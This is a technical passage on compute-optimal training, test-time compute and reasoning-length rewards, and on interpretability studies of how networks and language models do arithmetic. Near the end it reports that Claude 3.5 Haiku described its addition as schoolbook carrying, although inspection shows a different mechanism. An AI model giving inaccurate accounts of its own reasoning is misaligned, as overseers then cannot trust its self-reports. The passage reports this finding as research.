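All of this assumes new text for every step. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Muennighoff and colleagues, adapts the formula to repeated text by replacing D with an effective number of tokens. With U different tokens and R extra passes over them, this number is

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where R* is a fitted constant that controls how quickly repetition loses its value. If R* is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 passes over new text, sixteen are worth 10.5, and forty are worth 14.9. Even unlimited repetition is worth only 1 + R*, or 16. This resembles the pattern that *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports from the original experiments, where useful gains continued to about sixteen passes and ended at forty.

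The ceiling limits how far compute can reduce the shortfall. Suppose the 1.33 trillion tokens in our example are all the text there is. Even unlimited repetition would only reduce the data term from 0.077 to 0.028. The best weights for the layout would not change, because they depend on the distribution of text and not on how much anyone has collected.

Even this may be too optimistic, because the formula with D′ does not account for overfitting. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that size and data should not have separate, added terms when text repeats, because the effect of repetition depends on the size of the network. Their formula links the two and fits experiments with repeated text substantially better. They also tested a training method that randomly masks tokens, and estimated that it helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much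 unique text. So some of the shortfall that looks like a lack of data also depends on the training method.

### The training run as the program

If the machine is the training cluster, compute-optimal training is a bounded-optimality condition. It selects the training procedure whose network has the lowest loss, among all those that differ only in N and D and fit within the budget. The missing 0.077 nats don't violate this condition, because recovering them would exceed the budget.

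Predicted loss changes little near the optimum. It would be only 0.005 higher for a network half the size trained on twice as many tokens, or for one twice the size trained on half as many. The smaller network would be closer to the best weights for its own layout, with a shortfall of 0.059 instead of 0.077, and would take less compute to run.

But the comparison covers only two choices, N and D. A training procedure also includes the network's architecture, the optimiser, the schedule of step sizes and the mixture of texts, all of which the scaling formula holds fixed. Some of these affect the loss more than getting N and D exactly right. Hoffmann and colleagues found that planning the step sizes for a run more than 25% longer than the actual one clearly raised the loss. Even a transformer's shape, which Kaplan and colleagues found hardly mattered, can affect the loss more than a twofold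 error in size. In their tests, a short, wide transformer came within 3% of the loss of a deeper one of similar size, but 3% of a loss of 2 is 0.06, about twelve times the increase caused by the twofold error.

Researchers measure an improvement in the fixed choices by how much training compute it saves. If a new procedure reaches the old loss with a tenth of the compute, its efficiency gain is 10. Suppose someone finds such a procedure for our example, and using it with the original budget has the same effect as ten times as much compute, lowering the loss from 1.974 to 1.921. The old procedure then had a shortfall of at least 0.053 on this cluster, even though its N and D were perfectly balanced.

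The historical gains have been much larger than a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues estimated the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of about 22,000. Their *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that switching from Kaplan and colleagues' proportions to Hoffmann and colleagues' reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 for models the size of PaLM, which had 540 billion weights.

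Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where this gain came from. They removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. They also trained transformers and the older LSTMs at a range of sizes. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, they could account for a gain of 3,360 over an LSTM:

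| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From LSTMs to transformers with the older proportions | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

Choosing the model size N and the amount of data D well therefore accounts for about a sixth of the progress, and the rest comes from choices that compute-optimal training leaves fixed. An engineer in 2016 could have divided the compute budget perfectly between an LSTM's size and its data and still been very far from the best training program for the cluster.

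These figures are uncertain because the experiments used networks of at most 29 million weights. The advantage of transformers grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at one level of loss to 29 at a lower one, so the figure of 352 depends heavily on extrapolation. The calculated gain from rebalancing assumes that developers actually used the older proportions. Gains also don't simply multiply. Judging by their separate effects, the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested should together have saved a factor of 21.7 over their LSTM, but they saved only 7.9.

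The best balance between weights and tokens also depends on choices held fixed, such as the training text. For Gopher's budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gave an optimum of 40 billion weights on one collection of web text, while their fixed-budget method gave 73 billion on another, C4. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which better text lowered the optimal number of tokens per weight. A compute-optimal network is therefore optimal only for one training recipe, and a developer who changes the recipe has to measure again.

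### How reliable the split is

Nobody has proved that a transformer's loss must follow this formula. Hoffmann and colleagues motivated its form with results about simpler networks and optimisers, but fitted the exponents to their data. They also found that the best model size departs from a power law at large budgets. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, state that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for a modern language model on real text. Their theory predicts the exponent when data is the limit. It does so from how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how much a longer context helps prediction. The predictions matched their experiments on two small collections of text, but the theory doesn't cover the size term.

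The best evidence for extrapolating comes from predictions made in advance. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI predicted only the total loss as compute grows. The shortfall depends on how that total divides into three terms, and a formula can predict the total accurately while dividing it incorrectly.

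The Chinchilla data shows how easily this happens. Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the formula both without the five unusual runs and with them. For a network with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens, well inside the range of the data, both versions predict a loss of 2.53. The first version puts the data term at 0.36 and the second at 0.28. For a network of Chinchilla's size the fits differ more:

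| Fit | E | Size term | Data term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, without the five runs | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with the five runs | 1.89 | 0.084 | 0.041 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, on C4 | 1.87 | 0.078 | 0.077 |

All four fits give a positive shortfall, but the largest is more than three times the smallest. The first fit is known to be faulty, and the last uses different text, so the middle two are the fairest comparison. They still differ by almost a factor of two because of five of the 245 runs.

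Better fitting might not settle the matter. Researchers usually fit the constants by searching from many initial guesses and keeping the result with the smallest error. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and looked for other constants that fitted at least as well as that result. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute in each set, equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Poor searching caused part of this, but in an artificial example, two fits with errors provably within 1% of the minimum still gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

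*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) suggests replacing the formula with a small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D. This could find the best model size for a compute budget without assuming a particular curve. But it wouldn't divide the loss into terms, so estimating the shortfall would require extrapolating the network's predictions to unlimited data.

E is the least certain of the three as a statement about language. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of text, which is the loss a perfect predictor would have. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated a floor of about 1.7 nats from the point where two of their trends crossed, but warned that the crossing point was highly uncertain. The fit finds the loss that one family of networks, trained in one way, seems to approach, and a different architecture might go lower. If the data term is right, an error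 in E doesn't affect the shortfall for a given layout, because E is the same before and after more training. It does affect how far *any* program could improve on the network, so the shortfall for a chip or a cluster could be larger than the formula suggests.

The last difficulty is that people rarely want low loss for its own sake. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether better loss would keep improving performance on useful tasks. Chinchilla had lower loss than Gopher and better results on average. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, but it did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% against 37%. A difference like that in a single subject could be chance. The two models also used different optimisers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of loss.

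The same shortfall in nats can have very different effects on how many answers a network gets right. A shortfall of 0.077 nats per token could mean that the network is slightly underconfident about every word, which would hardly change what it writes. It could also mean that the network matches the best weights on 99 tokens out of 100 and loses 7.7 nats on the last, giving the right token less than a two-thousandth of the probability that the best weights would. If that token is the final digit of a sum, the network will almost certainly get the sum wrong.

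## Measurements of running cost and of how long models reason

Compute-optimal training limits the computation used to find a network's weights, while bounded optimality limits the computation the finished network uses. Developers pay for both, and counting both changes which network is best. Running cost matters especially for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

### Counting training and use together

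If a network has N weights, trains on D tokens and later processes D_use tokens, the earlier estimates of 6 FLOP per weight for each training token and 2 for each token in use give

total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_use.

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* looks for the network that reaches a chosen loss at the lowest total. Suppose we want the loss of a compute-optimal network with 13 billion weights, and we expect the network to process 2 trillion tokens in use. The corrected scaling formula from the previous section gives these costs, in units of 10^22 FLOP:

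| Weights | Training tokens | Training | Use | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 2.0 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| 7 billion | 580 billion | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 3 billion | 7 trillion | 12.6 | 1.2 | 13.8 |

The 7-billion-weight network needs more than twice as much text to reach the same loss, but it uses 12 billion fewer FLOP for each token after training. This saving offsets the extra training compute after about 330 billion tokens of use, and by 2 trillion tokens the total compute is 28% lower. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* gives a saving of 17% for the same two sizes, using the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published. The smallest network uses the least compute per token after training, but it needs so much training that it uses the most compute overall.

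The 7-billion-weight network also ends up closer to the best weights for its layout, with a data term of 0.104 nats per token instead of 0.139.

FLOP counts can understate how much a model costs to run. A model generates its output one token at a time, which may use only about 1% of a chip's capacity, whereas training typically uses 40–60%. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* calculates that, for 2 trillion tokens of use, a compute-optimal network with 70 billion weights needs 1.3% more FLOP than the best network of equal quality but costs 36% more. The developer also has to guess demand before training starts.

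### Exchanging training compute for running compute

A program can also make up for weaker weights by computing more each time it runs. Jones (2021) measured this tradeoff in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method that combines a network with a search through possible moves. After training, one can change the size of the search without changing the weights.

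On a 9×9 board, a player trained with ten times the compute needed about a fifteenth of the running compute to play equally well. This held until the search covered only a single position. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position.

If we take this rate as exact, we can work out how to divide a compute budget between training and running. Since 10^1.18 is about 15, using 1% more training compute reduces running compute by about 1.18%. Total compute is lowest when a small increase in training compute saves an equal amount of running compute, which happens when training compute is 1.18 times the running compute of all the games together. Training should then take about 54% of the total, however many games the player will play.

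Jones's strongest players also did as well as MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size, so with their search included they must have had little or no shortfall against it.

For language models, how well extra computation during answering substitutes for a larger model depends on the question. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a version of PaLM 2, an older Google model, on competition mathematics problems and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered each question once. The smaller model used extra computation to revise its answers, or to produce many answers and choose between them using scores from a second network.

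If the larger model has M times as many weights and both train on the same text, equal total compute lets the smaller model multiply its running compute by

M + 3 × (M − 1) × (training tokens / tokens of use).

The M is there because each token costs M times as much with the larger model, and the rest comes from the smaller model's cheaper training. For M = 14, the formula gives:

| Tokens of use per training token | Multiple of running compute |
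| --- | --- |
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

The smaller model with extra computation generally did better on easy and medium questions or when total use was low, while the larger model was often better for hard questions or heavy use.

Heavy use favoured a smaller network in the earlier result because that network made up for its size with longer training, which the developer pays for only once. Here the smaller network instead uses more computation on each question, so the extra expense grows with use.

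Snell and colleagues also found that choosing the method according to a question's difficulty could match ordinary sampling with a quarter of the computation, for example 64 answers instead of 256. However, they estimated difficulty from 2,048 answers per question and didn't include those answers in the total. A program that had to do this for each new question would use far more computation than it saved, so the result shows how much a program could save if it could judge difficulty with little computation. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) likewise found that the best use of extra computation depends on the problem's difficulty, the model and the network that scores its answers. With a well-chosen method, a model with 1 billion weights scored higher than one with 405 billion on a set of mathematics problems.

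### Choosing size, training and number of attempts together

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, combine the two kinds of cost in one formula. If a model makes k attempts at each question, one version of their law is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ,

where G and γ are fitted constants like the others. The developer sets one budget for training and another for running. With a running budget of C_run FLOP for each token position in the answer, a network with N weights can make C_run/(2N) attempts, so halving the network's size doubles the number of attempts.

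They fitted the law to 106 networks with 5 million to 901 million weights. It recommended much smaller networks, with much longer training, than the usual compute-optimal rule. On a word-prediction test called LAMBADA, they compared two networks with the same budgets:

| Weights | Training tokens per weight | Attempts | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 455 million | 21 | 2 | 27.3% |
| 37 million | About 3,100 | 27 | 49.9% |

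Small networks with long training also did best on the other seven tasks. They kept their advantage on the three tasks where Roberts and colleagues trained the networks further.

The score counts a question as solved if *any* attempt is correct. A network that is right 5% of the time would solve 75% of questions with 27 independent attempts, but if it had to submit one of those attempts at random, it would be right only 5% of the time. The law therefore suits tasks where a program can recognise a correct answer with little computation, such as writing code that has to pass a test. For other tasks, the program's value would have to take into account the computation needed to choose an answer and the mistakes made in choosing. The networks were tiny by current standards, so the recommendation for large models is an extrapolation.

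### Memorising moves before a game

Memorising moves before a game is a simple form of the same exchange. Orton's doctoral thesis, *Computationally Bounded Rationality From Three Perspectives* (2023), studies players who can get strong moves from an oracle before a game like chess but can remember only some of them. Preparation saves computation during the game, but the player's memory limits how much preparation is useful.

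Suppose a player can memorise the best reply to only one of two openings. The player wins 90% of games that begin with the opening they prepared for and 50% of the rest. If the openings are equally common, memorising either reply wins 70% of games. But an opponent who knows which reply the player has memorised will choose the other opening, and the player then wins only 50%. By choosing at random which reply to memorise, and keeping the choice secret, the player can again win 70% of games on average.

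Orton calculates how random the best strategies are in such games and gives efficient methods for finding the best response to a given opponent. Like memorised moves, a network's weights store the results of earlier computation, but the network can also produce answers for positions that never came up in training. A theory of memorised moves therefore covers only part of what training does.

A general theory of the exchange would be much harder to find. Orton points out that a theory describing optimal play for every game and every limited computer would have to cover a game whose goal is to factor large numbers. It would have to identify the best factoring program for each computer, and whether an efficient one exists is a famous open problem.

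### A reward with no price on time

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and its weights influence when it stops. Two models with the same architecture but different weights can therefore take different amounts of time to answer. Russell warned that in this case ordinary learning may not reach the bounded-optimal program.

Developers typically train these models by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on the final answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the reward doesn't depend on how long the model reasons, unless it reaches its maximum length before answering and earns 0. This reward favours weights that get 91% of questions right using 5,000 tokens per question over weights that get 90% right using 500, much as the learner in the earlier example chose the slower of two layouts. If both sets of weights were equally accurate,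 the reward would not favour the faster one.

The extra tokens are a fault only if the time or computing they use matters to the designer. If nobody minds waiting and the chip would otherwise be idle, the slower program is better. However, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found that reasoning models wrote far more tokens than ordinary language models on simple arithmetic and were hardly more accurate.

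### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Allowing more time can't lower the value of the best program, because a program can always stop early. So if a model's accuracy drops as it reasons for longer, the model is worse than the best program on that task, even when running time isn't penalized.

Gema and colleagues built tasks to look for such cases. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85–90% when the researchers asked for long reasoning. When the prompt contained irrelevant computer code instead, its accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on the probability version and improved with longer reasoning on the code version.

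In another set-up, models chose how long to reason. Gema and colleagues took five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. For DeepSeek R1, with five irrelevant statements in the prompt, accuracy was about 70% for the shortest answers and 30% for the longest. Differences in question difficulty can't explain this gap, because the comparison is between answers to the same questions. But a long answer may be a sign that the model was already confused, so cutting it short wouldn't necessarily improve accuracy. The Claude result is better evidence that longer reasoning itself lowers accuracy, because in that experiment the researchers changed the requested length.

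Results on logic puzzles were similar. When models chose their own length, accuracy generally fell as answers got longer. In the longest answers, they often tested one possibility after another and went back over earlier deductions. The models had 16,000 tokens for reasoning, and the researchers estimated that even the largest puzzles needed only about 6,400 for a direct solution, so lack of space wasn't the cause. When the researchers set the length, the results were mixed.

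Models can also change which evidence they rely on as they reason for longer. Claude Opus 4 was asked to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. As it reasoned for longer, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this.

These tasks don't show how often longer reasoning does harm in ordinary use, because Gema and colleagues designed them to expose failures. They also found that models stayed accurate with long reasoning on standard arithmetic tests. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so later ones may behave differently.

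### Training with a budget

One way to give time a price is to reward a model for keeping to a budget. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, started from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights and put a target length in each prompt. Their first reward was

(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|.

With a target of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens earns 0.85, but so does a correct answer of 500. This reward teaches the model to use a given amount of time, even when it could have finished sooner. They then trained the model further with a reward that treats the target as a maximum:

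0.5 + α × (target length − actual length), kept between 0 and 1, if the answer is correct; otherwise 0.

If α is again 0.0003 and the maximum is 2,000 tokens, a correct answer earns 0.8 after 1,000 tokens, 0.5 after 2,000 and 0.2 after 3,000.

The model trained with the maximum-length reward matched a version trained without length control, and often used as few as half the tokens of the model trained to hit exact lengths. On mathematics, the exact-length model missed its targets by about 3% on average, but on other kinds of questions it missed by 20–40%.

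Aggarwal and Welleck also tried to control the length of the original model's reasoning by cutting it off or inserting the word "Wait" to prolong it. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, this scored 20–25 percentage points lower than the length-trained models. On a machine with either token limit, the original weights with forced stopping therefore scored at least 20 points below the best program. Training on long reasoning had not made the model good at reasoning within short limits.

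Developers have also used these rewards on other models. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact-length reward and 100 with the maximum-length reward, at budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### Rewarding the value of computation

A fixed budget doesn't tell the model which questions deserve more time. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, use an idea from Russell and Eric Wefald's work of 1991, the *value of computation*. This is the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus the cost of the computation. For a chain of reasoning, their reward is

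ln(probability of the correct answer with the reasoning) − ln(probability without it) − price × number of tokens.

Suppose the penalty is 0.005 per token of reasoning, an invented figure, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 without reasoning. A chain of 100 tokens that raises this probability to 0.8 has a net gain of 1.39 − 0.50 = 0.89, where 1.39 is the increase in the natural log of the probability. A chain of 200 tokens that raises it to 0.9 has a net gain of only 1.50 − 1.00 = 0.50.

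De Sabbata and colleagues had the model write four chains for each question, kept those with above-average rewards, and trained the model to write chains like them. They repeated this five times. For comparison, they used STaR, a method that keeps chains whenever they lead to a correct answer, and the developers' own instruction-trained weights. The averages cover questions on science, common sense, mathematics and logic:

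| Network | Weights | Accuracy | Tokens written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| | Value of computation | 50.1% | 171 |
| | Instruction-trained | 53.2% | 259 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| | Value of computation | 63.5% | 146 |
| | Instruction-trained | 60.9% | 270 |

The differences in accuracy within each network are small enough to be partly chance, but the differences in length are clear. Penalizing token use cut tokens by 23% and 32% compared with STaR, with no loss of accuracy. The STaR weights therefore had a shortfall on these tasks for any designer who penalizes token use even slightly.

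For the 8-billion-weight network, the same is true of the instruction-trained weights. For the smaller network, it depends on how much accuracy one would give up to save a token. The instruction-trained weights gain 3.1 percentage points of accuracy but use 88 more tokens, so they are the better choice if saving a token is worth less than about 0.035 percentage points.

The model trained on the value of computation also produced reasoning that was up to 50% shorter on questions it could answer without reasoning than on other questions. The instruction-trained models hardly adjusted the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the question.

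Penalizing long reasoning can sometimes improve the answers too. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model that reasons about sound reached at most 76.5% accuracy without a penalty for excessive reasoning, and 77.1% with one. The gain is small, but it came with shorter reasoning, of only 35 to 40 tokens.

However, using fewer tokens doesn't always take less time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared one long chain of reasoning with several shorter chains written in parallel, followed by a majority vote (*Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, 2025). The single long chain needed fewer tokens for the same accuracy, but the parallel chains reached it up to 1.6 times faster. A penalty on tokens would therefore favour the slower program, even if the designer wanted to shorten people's wait.

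## Inspection of the mechanisms inside trained networks

Timing a single pass can't reveal wasted operations, because every setting of the weights takes equally long. To find them, researchers have to look inside the network and identify its *circuits*. A circuit here is a part of a trained network that carries out an identifiable computation, such as adding two numbers. (The circuits of logic gates in complexity theory are something else.)

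Whether a circuit is efficient depends on which resource is measured. In the table, a *unit*, or neuron, is one of the intermediate numbers that a layer computes.

| Resource | Limit on the machine | Effect of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running time of one pass | Fixed by the layout | None |
| Number of units and weights | Fixed by the layout | Computations compete for them when there are too few |
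| Size of the weights | Only the largest number the format can hold | Training often penalises large weights |

A circuit can use little of one resource but a lot of another. For example, the squared weights of a circuit with a hundred weights of 0.1 add up to 1, while those of a circuit with two weights of 3 add up to 18. A penalty on squared weights therefore favours the first circuit, even though it has fifty times as many weights.

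If the machine is the network's layout, only the score counts, so using fewer units helps only if the network can use the spare ones for something else. A weight of 3 takes the same memory and multiplication time as a weight of 0.1, so small weights matter only because they affect which program training finds.

### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-understood circuits do modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got its training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes over the data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. This delayed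 generalisation is called *grokking*.

The trained network uses what Nanda and colleagues call Fourier multiplication:

1. It places each number a on a circle at the angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the point as cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. It adds the two angles by multiplying these coordinates: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), with a similar formula for the sine. Going past a full turn takes care of the remainder.
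3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.
4. It repeats this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

One frequency would be enough with perfect arithmetic, but the best wrong answer would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. This network mainly used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59. The larger gap lets the network give confident answers without very large weights.

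To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, and its performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved performance. They also replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, which lowered the loss on unseen pairs from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047. If some setting of the weights can produce those cleaner scores, the trained weights fell short of the lowest possible loss, but by a negligible amount.

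Other networks have learned similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features in a model that generates images of the answers, and the model combines them using the same trigonometric formulas.

### Another method for a different layout

The multiplication in step 2 is easier for some layouts than for others. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the above method the Clock. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with one with constant attention, which couldn't use attention to multiply. Both learned to add modulo 59 perfectly, but the second used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

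The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 6 on the clock. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which ordinary units can compute easily, instead of multiplication.

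The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With an odd number such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but near-opposites still cause errors. The network makes up for this by using several circles in which different pairs are opposite. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. The standard transformer got every sum right with three circles.

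The Clock therefore needs fewer circles, but it needs an architecture that can multiply. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, networks with strong attention mostly learned the Clock and those with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza. Both kinds of network reached 100% accuracy, so both have zero shortfall on this task.

Many networks used neither method. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only about a third arranged the numbers in circles, and among networks with two to four layers, 6–12% did. Networks also differ in how many frequencies they use. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), transformers with one hidden layer used three to eight, while networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for addition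 modulo 113.

The same paper cites a proof that the Fourier solution maximises the margin, which is the gap between the right answer's score and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. The margin is usually measured with the size of the weights held fixed, so the proof concerns how efficiently the network uses weight size. It does not establish whether 56 frequencies are a good use of units.

### Why a general circuit replaces memorisation

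During grokking, the network already answers its training pairs correctly before it learns the general method, so it isn't obvious why further training should change it. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to *weight decay*, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large output scores with small weights. They argue that the network memorises first because that is quicker to learn, then shifts to the general circuit because that circuit gives equally confident answers with smaller weights.

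The advantage depends on the amount of data. Each additional training pair gives a memorising circuit more to store, but a general circuit already handles it. As an invented example, suppose that, for equally confident answers, the squared weights of the general circuit add up to 600, while those of the memorising circuit add up to 0.5 for each training pair. The memorising circuit then has the smaller total below 1,200 pairs and the larger total above that. Doubling the strength of the penalty on squared weights doubles the penalty for both circuits, so the threshold doesn't change.

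Varma and colleagues tested four predictions with one-layer transformers that added modulo 113.

- **Memorisation gets more expensive with more data, but the general circuit doesn't.** To get networks that could only memorise, they used random labels. These networks needed larger weights for the same scores as the data grew, while networks with only the general circuit did not. The costs varied a lot between runs, and a few memorising networks were cheaper than general ones.
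- **A network can lose the general method.** They trained a network on all the pairs until it was 100% accurate, then continued on a small subset. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero.
- **The strength of weight decay doesn't affect this loss.** The curves of final accuracy against the size of the subset were almost identical for different strengths.
- **Some networks near the critical size end up with a mixture.** At least 6 of 200 runs, on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, clearly finished with middling accuracy. One example reached 83%. The theory allowed for this outcome but didn't strictly require it.

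These are good tests because nobody had reported the second or the fourth effect. The explanation is incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, though it is slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has some further bias towards small weights. They also expect a language model to contain many circuits that contribute to different parts of its behaviour, so clear competition between two of them may be unusual.

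The second test also shows that this kind of efficiency differs from bounded optimality. Before the extra training, the network added every pair correctly, so no program for the machine could have been more accurate. Training on the subset then replaced its program with one that was much worse at the full task, although the machine hadn't changed and the old weights would have stayed perfectly accurate on the subset. This happened because training rewarded smaller weights, and memorising a few pairs takes smaller weights than adding every pair correctly.

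### Arithmetic in language models

A language model learns arithmetic alongside everything else in its training text, and its method is harder to identify. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. While a model worked on a problem such as 226 − 68, they replaced one component's output with its output on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If this changed the answer, the component mattered. In Llama3-8B, the components they identified this way accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the four basic operations, by a measure based on the score of the correct answer.

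Within those parts, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, did most of the computation. Many of them followed simple rules. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others were active when the first number was even or when the operands fell in some range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to such rules. No single rule is enough to find that 226 − 68 is 158, but together they give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

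Switching off the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems that type applied to by 29 percentage points, from an average of 95%. The other rules often still produced the right answer. In Pythia, the same mechanism accounted for most of the accuracy from the earliest stage at which the model was good at arithmetic.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a mechanism more like the Clock. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. All three represented a number as a position on a line and on four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period-10 circle gives the last digit, and the period-2 circle shows whether the number is even. Together, the line and the circles form a generalised helix, which takes nine coordinates to describe.

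To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in the prompt and then inserted the fitted helix for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's full internal state. Attention in the middle layers brings the two numbers' helices together, the next few layers build a helix for the sum, and the last layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model combines the helices with the same trigonometric formulas as the Clock, but they couldn't isolate that step.

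Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic give a third account in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which studies the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. They replaced the model's neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, each a pattern of activity that stands for some property of the text. They then traced which features influenced which, and checked the results by changing features in the original model. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses a memorised table to find that the sum ends in 5, since the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

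Splitting the addition into two paths saves storage. A table of all the sums of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, while a table for the last digits has only 100, and the other path only has to approximate the sum. The model also uses the 6-and-9 feature outside arithmetic problems, for instance to predict the end time of an astronomical measurement or the year of a journal volume. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so its own explanation can't replace inspection of the network.

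These findings conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to even numbers can be described either as a heuristic or as reading the period-2 circle. A neuron for sums near 92 could get its information from the line and the circle with the longest period. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that adds on circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 in parallel, with each circle giving part of the answer. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such periodic features matter but regard them as only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods the model uses.

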